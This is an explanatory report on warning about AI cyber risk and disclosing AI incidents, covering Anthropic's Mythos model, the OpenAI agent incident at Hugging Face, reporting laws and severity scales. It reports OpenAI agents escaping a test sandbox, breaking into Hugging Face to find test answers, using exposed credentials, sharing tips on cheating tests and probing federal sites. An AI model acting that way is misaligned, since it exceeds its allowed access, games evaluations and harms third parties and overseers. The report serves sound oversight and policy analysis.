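Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used it to find thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It decided against a general release and instead gave access to eleven large organisations, among them Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to fix the flaws in their software before other people had similar models.

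Anthropic's claim about what Mythos could do was firm, and outsiders could check parts of it. The company published details of some flaws that the software's owners had already fixed. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a code that will let anyone confirm later that the findings were not altered, much like the sealed copy that a forecaster can leave with an auditor. Its claim about the consequences was less definite. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long and wrote that the fallout "could be severe".

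On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that the meeting was meant to ensure the banks knew of the risk and were taking precautions. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* reports that Anthropic had briefed officials and key industry figures before the release.

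The officials chose their audience well, since a chief executive can order faster patching (installing security fixes) and pay for it. The warning could have been mistaken for part of Anthropic's court dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, but some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was the financial system. What the bankers were asked to do, and by when, is not public. JPMorgan was the only bank among the eleven organisations named as able to use the model, and its chief executive could not attend, so the chief executives who did attend were warned about a model that their banks had not been named as able to use.

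Three days later Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic, however, said it had no plans to release this version generally and wanted better safeguards before it released other models of the same class. Neither condition included a date or a test that outsiders could apply.

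### Regulators outside Washington

The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) follows what financial regulators said over the next three months. On 16 April Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". On 1 May Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, said banks of all sizes were worried about access to the model. At the end of May Bailey said UK banks had still not worked out access.

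Regulators had therefore warned many banks about a danger but could not offer them the tool that its maker recommended as a defence. The banks could still prepare, and Kutler and Weldon cite a finding by Deloitte, a consultancy, that many institutions were setting up command centres and rules for deciding which flaws to fix first. But Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, thought most institutions had "no clear owner" for how quickly something gets fixed.

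### Second thoughts in May

A month after the announcement, a Reuters story carried by TechCentral reported that the early fears were looking overstated. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but saw a large communication gap between practitioners and policymakers. He thought policymakers were reacting before anyone knew how the model's abilities would translate into real attacks. A researcher with early access said that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle. The hard part was checking and fixing them without breaking anything.

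The think tank CSIS took a similar view that spring. Its *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* calls fears of fully autonomous attacks "understandable, but misplaced", because criminals mostly use AI to run familiar attacks faster and more cheaply. This view implies patching quickly and building layers of defence, so that one flaw doesn't give an attacker access to everything. A bank would have taken many of the same steps whether it believed Anthropic or CSIS.

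A month without a disaster was weak evidence that the warning was exaggerated, because only about 50 organisations had the model. The same Reuters story mentioned Google's announcement on 11 May that it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to find a previously unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale.

The evidence of Mythos's ability became stronger. In its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

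### June: a voluntary order, a ban and a warning from five countries

Early in June President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. This modest step didn't depend on any forecast being right.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a limited version recently released to the public. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, though it said that the security issue the government had raised did not warrant this. The Commerce Secretary eased the restrictions on 26 June and lifted them on 30 June, subject to negotiated conditions.

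More than 100 security specialists and executives had asked the government to reverse the directive. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, they wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and warned against taking good tools from defenders while adversaries were advancing. Their letter is a stronger argument against the directive than against the original warning. If other models can do the same work, switching off one achieves little, and the general danger is larger than the attention to Mythos suggested.

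The most alarming claim of the month was third-hand. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). On 23 June an unnamed official made the weaker claim to the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. Both were describing tests that US agencies ran in cooperation with Anthropic. The NSA and the company declined to comment, so the public doesn't know how much access the testers gave the model at the start, which could completely change what the result means.

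The cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes alliance, issued a joint warning on 22 June. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) contains the sentence "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies were writing about how soon AI models would transform the means of attack and defence. CyberScoop took this to mean that they expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year, and noted that they cited no secret sources. The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney wrote in a summary that models able to launch attacks that would overwhelm governments and businesses were months away. A hurried reader could easily have taken any of these as a forecast that the attacks themselves were months away.

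This warning gave leaders much better guidance on what to do than the others did. The agencies told them to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that none of this was new. Their warning had no expiry date, although they wrote that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months, which is a good reason to include one.

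### Attacks up to December

No attack since April has clearly matched the fears that prompted the Treasury meeting, but reports of attackers using AI have become much more common. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 such attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Cases in which AI carried out part of the attack rose from 13 to 79.

The database counts published reports, and researchers were probably looking harder after April. Only 57 of its 289 cases since 2023 have two or more independent publishers. Still, extra attention seems unlikely to explain all of a sixfold rise.

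Some recent cases suggest that an attacker now needs little manpower. *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes one operator who used twelve AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. In another case, people kept installing an AI hacking tool after it was removed from the hosting site GitHub. Researchers found 8,427 of the tool's control consoles online, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). These cases support the general warning about AI, but they are much weaker evidence about Mythos because attackers had many other models to choose from.

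The security company VulnCheck draws the opposite lesson from a different count. By 9 November it had identified 442 published flaws that Anthropic had found, and attackers had exploited two of them, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Another VulnCheck employee counted 1,363 exploited flaws among the 100,000 published in 2026, and at that rate attackers would have exploited about six of the 442.

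This is reasonable evidence that the flaws were less useful to criminals than the publicity implied, but it doesn't test the warning, which was about flaws that attackers would find for themselves. Anthropic reports flaws to the people who can fix them, so attackers have less chance to exploit them before they are fixed.

### Patches and outages

Anthropic has kept a public count of the flaws it reports to the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

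| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

In May Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw had only begun. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, more than five months later maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws. VulnCheck found 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. Both figures are small, which matters more than the difference between them. Patches also protect people only once they are installed.

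The delay comes mainly from a shortage of people. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Some reports also wasted their time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed under the older process, but that is weak evidence of the accuracy of reports that skip their review.

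Companies that fix their own code have moved faster. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws under Project Glasswing.

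All this patching can also cause outages. In the earlier example of the bank, a rushed patch carried a 1% chance of one. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists several outages within a week in November, at Microsoft on the 11th, the Federal Aviation Administration on the 13th, JPMorgan on the 16th, and Apple, Marriott and the NSA on the 17th. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Hackers did breach an unclassified system at the CIA that month, but it was not clear who was responsible.

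Only the NSA's outage has an official explanation that involves the rush to patch. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems did not come back up after the agency patched flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. AI had helped find those flaws, though the Associated Press did not say which model. Microsoft blamed its outage on a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer and said AI was not the cause. Security specialists told Reuters that hurried patching was probably a major factor in the run of outages. That is plausible, but some of them sell security services, and none is reported to have inspected the failed systems.

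### Whether the warning was right

The warning got people to act. Within two weeks it had reached the heads of major banks and two central banks, and defenders later found thousands of serious flaws. Nobody can count any attacks it may have prevented.

The critics have a stronger case against the claim that Mythos was far ahead of everything else. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The security specialists' letter was milder. The British test results suggest that the model was ahead at carrying out a whole simulated attack, at least for a time, but the leaked blog post made a broader claim. Schneier also objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. The hashes only partly address this objection, because they prove that a finding existed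 on a given date, but outsiders can't judge how serious it is until the company publishes the details.

Anthropic was also selling the product it warned about. It gave partners up to $100 million in credits to use Mythos and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once partners had used the credits, they would pay $25 for every million tokens (pieces of text) that the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. The warning itself could help sales. Thomas Vartanian, who directs a financial technology and security centre, thinks banks will have to work out whether the law expects them to have such a tool to show they took enough care. On the other hand, Anthropic gave up revenue by restricting the model, and some of the evidence of the danger came from Google, Mozilla and a government tester. Its critics have interests too. VulnCheck sells information about flaws, and some signatories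 of the letter regularly use rival models.

Nobody can score the forecast of large attacks, and the wording of the main warnings shows why.

| Date | Warning | Chance | Period | Action requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Anthropic to US officials, as Axios reported it | "Much more likely" | 2026 | None reported |
| 7 April | Anthropic's public announcement | "Could be severe" | Before long | Partners to fix their own software |
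| 7 April | Treasury and Federal Reserve to bank chiefs | None reported | None reported | Take precautions |
| 22 June | Five Eyes agencies to business leaders | None | "Months" | Five practical steps |

If "much more likely" meant a rise from 5% to 20%, the chance of a year without a large attack fell from 95% to 80%, so a 2026 without one would favour the sceptics by only about 1.2 to 1. And if the Acronis case counts as large-scale because it reached 11 countries, 2026 has already had a large attack. On the present evidence, Anthropic was right about what the model could do, overstated how far ahead it was, and made a forecast that will probably remain unscored even after the year ends.

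### The warning rewritten

Anthropic or the Treasury could have given the bank chiefs something like this on 7 April. The figures are invented.

"We estimate a 6% chance that, by 31 December 2026, a cyberattack will stop at least one of the eight largest US banks from processing customers' payments for more than 24 hours. Our forecasters' estimates range from 2% to 15%. Without models like Mythos, our estimate would have been 3%. We expect another developer to have a similar model by October. We recommend that by 15 May you list every system that faces the internet and rehearse patching all of them within three days. Because Anthropic sells Mythos, we also recommend asking a government tester for its own results. We will revise these figures on 1 July, and this warning expires on 31 December."

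A bank chief could compare this with the cost of acting. If the eight banks are equally exposed, 6% for the group is about 0.8% for each, and the lowest estimate is about 0.25%. A $1 million rehearsal that would halve a $1 billion loss is worthwhile if the bank's risk is above 0.2%, so the bank should do it whichever forecaster is right. A $5 million programme with the same effect is worthwhile above 1%, which only the highest estimates reach. The bank could reasonably wait for the July revision before paying for that.

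The definition would also have settled arguments in November, when JPMorgan's payments were delayed and some people online suspected a hidden cause. The delays would not have counted under the rewritten warning, because the bank traced them to a software bug and payments were slow rather than stopped for a day. A regulator could have asked each bank for its list on 15 May.

A quiet year would still be almost no evidence about the 6%, so Anthropic could have added forecasts that are easier to check. For example, it could have forecast the number of reported attacks in 2026 in which AI did some of the work. If it had said 30 to 60, the 79 cases by 17 November would already have shown that it had underestimated the growth, or at least the growth in reporting. It could also have forecast the share of flaws that maintainers would patch within 90 days. A forecast of half would have proved too high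 by the autumn, and officials would have learned that there were too few people to write the patches.

The 1 July revision would have been useful for a different reason. Anthropic would have had to say whether its 6% figure had gone up or down at a time when officials were hearing both that Mythos had broken into classified systems and that it was nothing special. The government had lifted its ban the day before, and the Five Eyes statement was nine days old.

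Maintainers would need a separate message, because they write many of the patches and were not at the Treasury. They need to know how many reports will arrive each month, which flaws to fix first and who will pay for the extra hours, not the chance of an attack on a bank.

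## Report an AI incident before the facts are complete

The warnings about Claude Mythos concerned possible attacks, but in July 2026 OpenAI had to tell people about an attack its own models had already carried out, while it was still finding out what they had done.

Soon after an AI incident, it is often unclear why it happened, how far it spread and whether it will happen again. Other organisations mostly need to know whether it will happen again, which is a forecast that depends on the cause and the spread. If an AI agent has damaged one hospital's records, a second hospital faces little risk if the cause was a setting that only the first one used, but a serious risk if it was a fault in software they share. Investigators may need days to find out which. OpenAI published its full account of the July incident 36 days after its first statement. The first message therefore has to go out with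 gaps, and some of it will often be wrong.

### The Hugging Face incident

The first public notice came from the victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts, and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

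Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It called its findings preliminary and added to them in stages, ending with *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a full technical report.

| Date | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| 21 July | During an internal test of hacking ability, its models got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. One was a "pre-release model" |
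| 28 July | That model was a research prototype never meant for release. The models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services |
| 29 July | A security firm was checking its account of events, and two research groups would assess the models' behaviour |
| 26 August | One of its teams had seen warning signs in late May. The agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, an alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |

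Later accounts mostly added to the first statement rather than contradicting it, but readers in July could easily have misunderstood two things. The word "pre-release" suggested that customers would soon have the model. OpenAI also wrote, correctly, that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it did not mention that this took more than a week. Reuters reported the delay within days. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, OpenAI replied that the story contained several inaccuracies and did not answer when asked what they were. OpenAI's August timeline shows nine days between the break-in and the discovery of who was behind it.

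On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that, "based on our review to date", it had found no other activity of that severity. This is a good model for reporting an incomplete finding because it limits the claim to what the company had examined. By late September, OpenAI had disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour and confirmed that its agents had used a German wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests. None of these seems to have been on the scale of the Hugging Face incident. But Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki incident, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

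### Underplayed and overstated

Some critics thought the July statement understated the incident. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who objected to OpenAI calling the affair a "partnership" when Hugging Face had caught an intruder that turned out to be OpenAI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container, and said nobody would marvel at the chemical. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI in August that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated as intended.

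Others thought the statement oversold the models. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports the view that OpenAI benefited by presenting its models as dangerous and itself as a responsible steward. One interviewee called the statement "very good storytelling".

Both complaints are partly right, and they are compatible. OpenAI described what its models could do in some detail but its own failures only briefly. It asked little of outsiders beyond giving general advice and encouraging security teams to apply for access to its models. A company that ran a similar service needed to know whether the agents might have used its systems too, but the first details about other services came a week later.

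It is also unclear which authorities OpenAI told. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement. The FBI declined to tell Combs whether OpenAI had contacted it. The office of Rep. Greg Casar of Texas later complained in a letter that OpenAI's reply to his questions named no agency.

The August account was much more useful for judging whether something similar could happen again. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents had kept trying riskier and riskier methods on problems that may have had no solution. OpenAI had also run the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that its ordinary product settings could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its newer monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before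 the break-in. Other developers could check their own tests for possibly unsolvable tasks and missing safeguards. OpenAI never gave a probability of another incident, although it expected such incidents to become more common.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most powerful models. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices.

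| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Much the same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
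| How sure the reporter must be | Has discovered the incident | Has determined that it occurred | Has established that the AI system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, suspicion is enough |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
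| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | In practice, hardly at all |

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives California's deadlines, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts them with New York's. New York's definitions are close to California's because the legislature amended the RAISE Act to match, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

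Article 73 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. But EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products, so the article applies to almost nobody yet. OpenAI's general-purpose models come under Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days for these reports, with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The Next Web points out that the wiki incident did not fit neatly into the code's categories.

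California may not have required OpenAI to report the July incident either. Nobody died or was hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the models had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether the models did that. The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

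The starting point of each deadline matters as much as its length. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's 15 days would have run out on 4 August. If it discovered the incident when one of its teams saw an agent on the internet without permission in late May, the deadline would have passed in June, before anyone broke into Hugging Face. New York allows only 72 hours, but according to Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, they start only when the developer has determined that an incident occurred, so a slow investigation postpones the report. The bill that New York's legislature first passed started the deadline when the developer had a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. That standard is better for warnings, because a company can hold a reasonable belief weeks before it reaches a determination. The Department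 of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power, so it may be able to settle what counts as a determination.

All three laws allow for incomplete information. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later, and a Californian developer can amend its report. New York's governor wanted developers to be able to state the limits of their knowledge when someone else had modified the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

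State laws require little detail in incident reports, though. California's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the text on Counsel Stack. New York's list, quoted by IRMI, is the same. A developer can meet both requirements without estimating the chance of recurrence, suggesting an action or promising another report. The reports also go to a state office, so a hospital using the same model may never see them.

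OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, adopted in September, covers much less serious events than the laws do. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Twelve business days are at least 16 calendar days, one more than California allows for a critical incident. Complex cases involving third parties, such as the Hugging Face incident, take longer still, although outsiders most need to know about these quickly. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and it should always do so for third-party cases.

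### Pausing before the causes are known

OpenAI also had to decide what to do about its own research before it knew what had gone wrong. On 18 August, eight days before publishing its full account, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and "preliminary evidence" that its next model, Astra, might cross its highest capability threshold for hacking.

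OpenAI also introduced a rule for acting on incomplete facts. When the monitoring system raises an alert of the highest priority, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing suits a training run because staff can restart it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks.

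The next test came on 20 September, when an agent in a training exercise got past a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. According to 吴 (2026), *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's technical account, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and staff ended the run after two and a half hours. If the alert was of the highest priority, ending the run took much longer than the August rule allowed. Still, the new monitoring was a large improvement, since the warning signs of late May had gone nearly eight weeks without a proper response. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

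OpenAI responded with a second, wider pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October, so the public seems to have learned of it about five days after it began.

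The federal cases show that a reporter needs to know little before warning somebody. The agents had gathered only public information, but they had used developer keys they found at the Department of Education and had reposted material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents which appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack the education department's site. OpenAI had not confirmed this, but it warned the agencies anyway. The warning took very little effort, and the agencies could search their own records, which OpenAI could not do. Both agencies then said they had found no harm or no access to private information.

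An eleven-day pause on incomplete facts is easy to defend, but the decision to restart is harder to judge. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, but outsiders could not have checked in October whether it had met that condition. It would have been better to name a condition outsiders could check at the start, such as an outside tester failing to break out of the new environment after a week of trying.

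### Severity scales

A colour or number lets people react to an event before they read the details. Weather warning colours mostly apply to forecasts, while an incident scale rates an event that has already begun.

The best-known example is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced in 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials rate the radiation that reached people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the loss of the safety layers that should prevent an accident. The highest of these ratings becomes the event's level, so an event that harms nobody can reach level 3, as the 1989 fire at Spain's Vandellòs nuclear plant did.

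Early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan's nuclear regulator rated the Fukushima accident level 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami, then raised it to level 5 on 18 March and to level 7, the highest level, on 12 April. Chernobyl is also rated level 7, although the regulator estimated at the time that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radiation.

AI has no comparably established scale. OpenAI's Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit standards even for disclosure. The closest equivalent is a set of terms the OECD proposed in 2024. An AI "hazard" could plausibly lead to harm, an "incident" has led to harm, and either can be "serious". The most severe category is a "disaster", which disrupts a community so badly that it may be unable to cope.

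| Scale | What it rates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weather colours | Likelihood and impact together | Whether yellow means a likely minor event or an unlikely severe one |
| Nuclear event scale | Harm, damaged barriers and lost safety layers | The chance of recurrence and what people should do |
| OECD terms for AI | Actual or plausible harm | How many safeguards failed |

A severity scale helps a minister decide which of ten reports to read first, and a change of level shows that the situation has changed. It also gives journalists a more consistent description to quote than "unprecedented". But a single rating can hide the most important fact. The July incident did fairly minor harm, because the agents obtained limited private data and did not affect OpenAI's customers, but it was a very serious failure of safeguards, because the agents gained administrator access to one of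 OpenAI's own research clusters and nobody stopped them for days. People who consider only the harm or only the safeguards will think that everyone else is exaggerating or covering up.

An AI incident scale should publish two ratings, one for the harm so far and one for the safeguards that failed. It should mark early ratings as provisional, and somebody other than the developer should set them, because a developer may gain from a rating that is too low or too high. Neither rating would measure how likely the incident is to recur, so the message to decision makers still has to include that estimate.

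### Three updates on one incident

In this invented example, a supplier's AI agent books appointments at 40 hospitals. On the morning of Tuesday 6 April, staff at one hospital find that it cancelled 1,140 appointments overnight without instruction. The security agency writes to the other 39 hospitals after 24 hours, 72 hours and 15 days, the deadlines in the Californian and New York laws.

"Update 1, Wednesday 7 April. An AI booking agent that you also use cancelled 1,140 appointments at one hospital on Monday night. Staff there have switched it off. We do not know the cause, and nobody has yet checked whether the agent changed other records. If all of you leave it running normally, we estimate a 20% chance that it will cancel appointments at another hospital in the next seven days. Our estimates run from 5% to 40%. By 18:00 today, please switch to approval mode, in which staff confirm every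 change, and look for unexplained cancellations since Saturday. We will write again on Friday morning, or at once if we hear that a second hospital is affected."

The agency reached 20% by splitting the question in two. It thought there was a 40% chance that the cause was in software the hospitals share and, if so, a 50% chance that another hospital would be affected within a week. If the cause was local, the risk elsewhere was close to zero, so the overall estimate was 40% times 50%, or 20%.

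Approval mode takes two hours of staff time a day, which costs about £350 a week. If it would prevent nearly all of a £300,000 loss, switching to it is worthwhile when a hospital's chance of that loss is above about 0.12%. If there is a 20% chance that at least one of 39 equally exposed hospitals suffers the loss, each hospital's chance is at least 0.5%. Even the lowest estimate, 5%, puts each hospital's chance at 0.13% or more, so every hospital should switch.

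The message also says that nobody has checked the other records. "We have no evidence that other records were affected" would have been true too, but many readers would have assumed somebody had checked.

"Update 2, Friday 9 April. We need to correct our first message. A second hospital has found 12 appointments that the agent cancelled on the same night. The agent also cancelled 35 repeat prescriptions at the first hospital, and staff are contacting the patients. The supplier has reproduced the fault and traced it to Saturday's software update, which 24 of you received. We do not know whether the agent changed anything else. If those 24 return to automatic mode, we estimate a 60% chance of new cancellations within seven days. In approval mode, the chance is about 2%. If you received the update, stay in approval mode, remove the agent's access to prescriptions today and check every change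 since Saturday. The other 15 of you can return to normal. We will write again on 21 April, or sooner if a patient comes to harm."

The estimate has tripled because the agency is now 90% sure that the update is to blame, and thinks the faulty version would cause another incident within a week about two times in three. The earlier 20% was a fair estimate when the cause was unknown, but the first message was wrong about the extent. It described one affected hospital when there were already two, and the agency found out because it had asked everyone to look. The new message also tells 15 hospitals that they can stop, which takes one sentence and will make them more willing to act next time.

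"Update 3, Wednesday 21 April. The agent's update contained a new instruction to tidy old entries, and the agent cancelled every booking whose referral had expired. It cancelled 1,152 appointments at two hospitals and 38 prescriptions. One patient missed a medicine and spent a night in hospital. We do not know why the supplier's tests missed the fault, or whether other instructions could have similar effects. The supplier has corrected the agent and run it through 3,000 simulated nights without an unrequested cancellation. Three hospitals have agreed to return to automatic mode for 14 days. We put the chance of a recurrence there at no more than about 4%, if the simulations resemble real nights. Everyone else who received the agent's update should stay in approval mode. We will write again on 5 May, when this warning expires unless we renew it."

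The 4% comes from dividing three by the number of cases without a fault. After 3,000 nights without one, the true rate is probably below three in 3,000, or 0.1% a night. Three hospitals running for 14 nights make 42 nights, which gives a risk of up to about 4%. If all 25 hospitals that received the update had switched back at once, the same calculation would have given a risk of up to about 30% over the fortnight, which is why the agency started with three.
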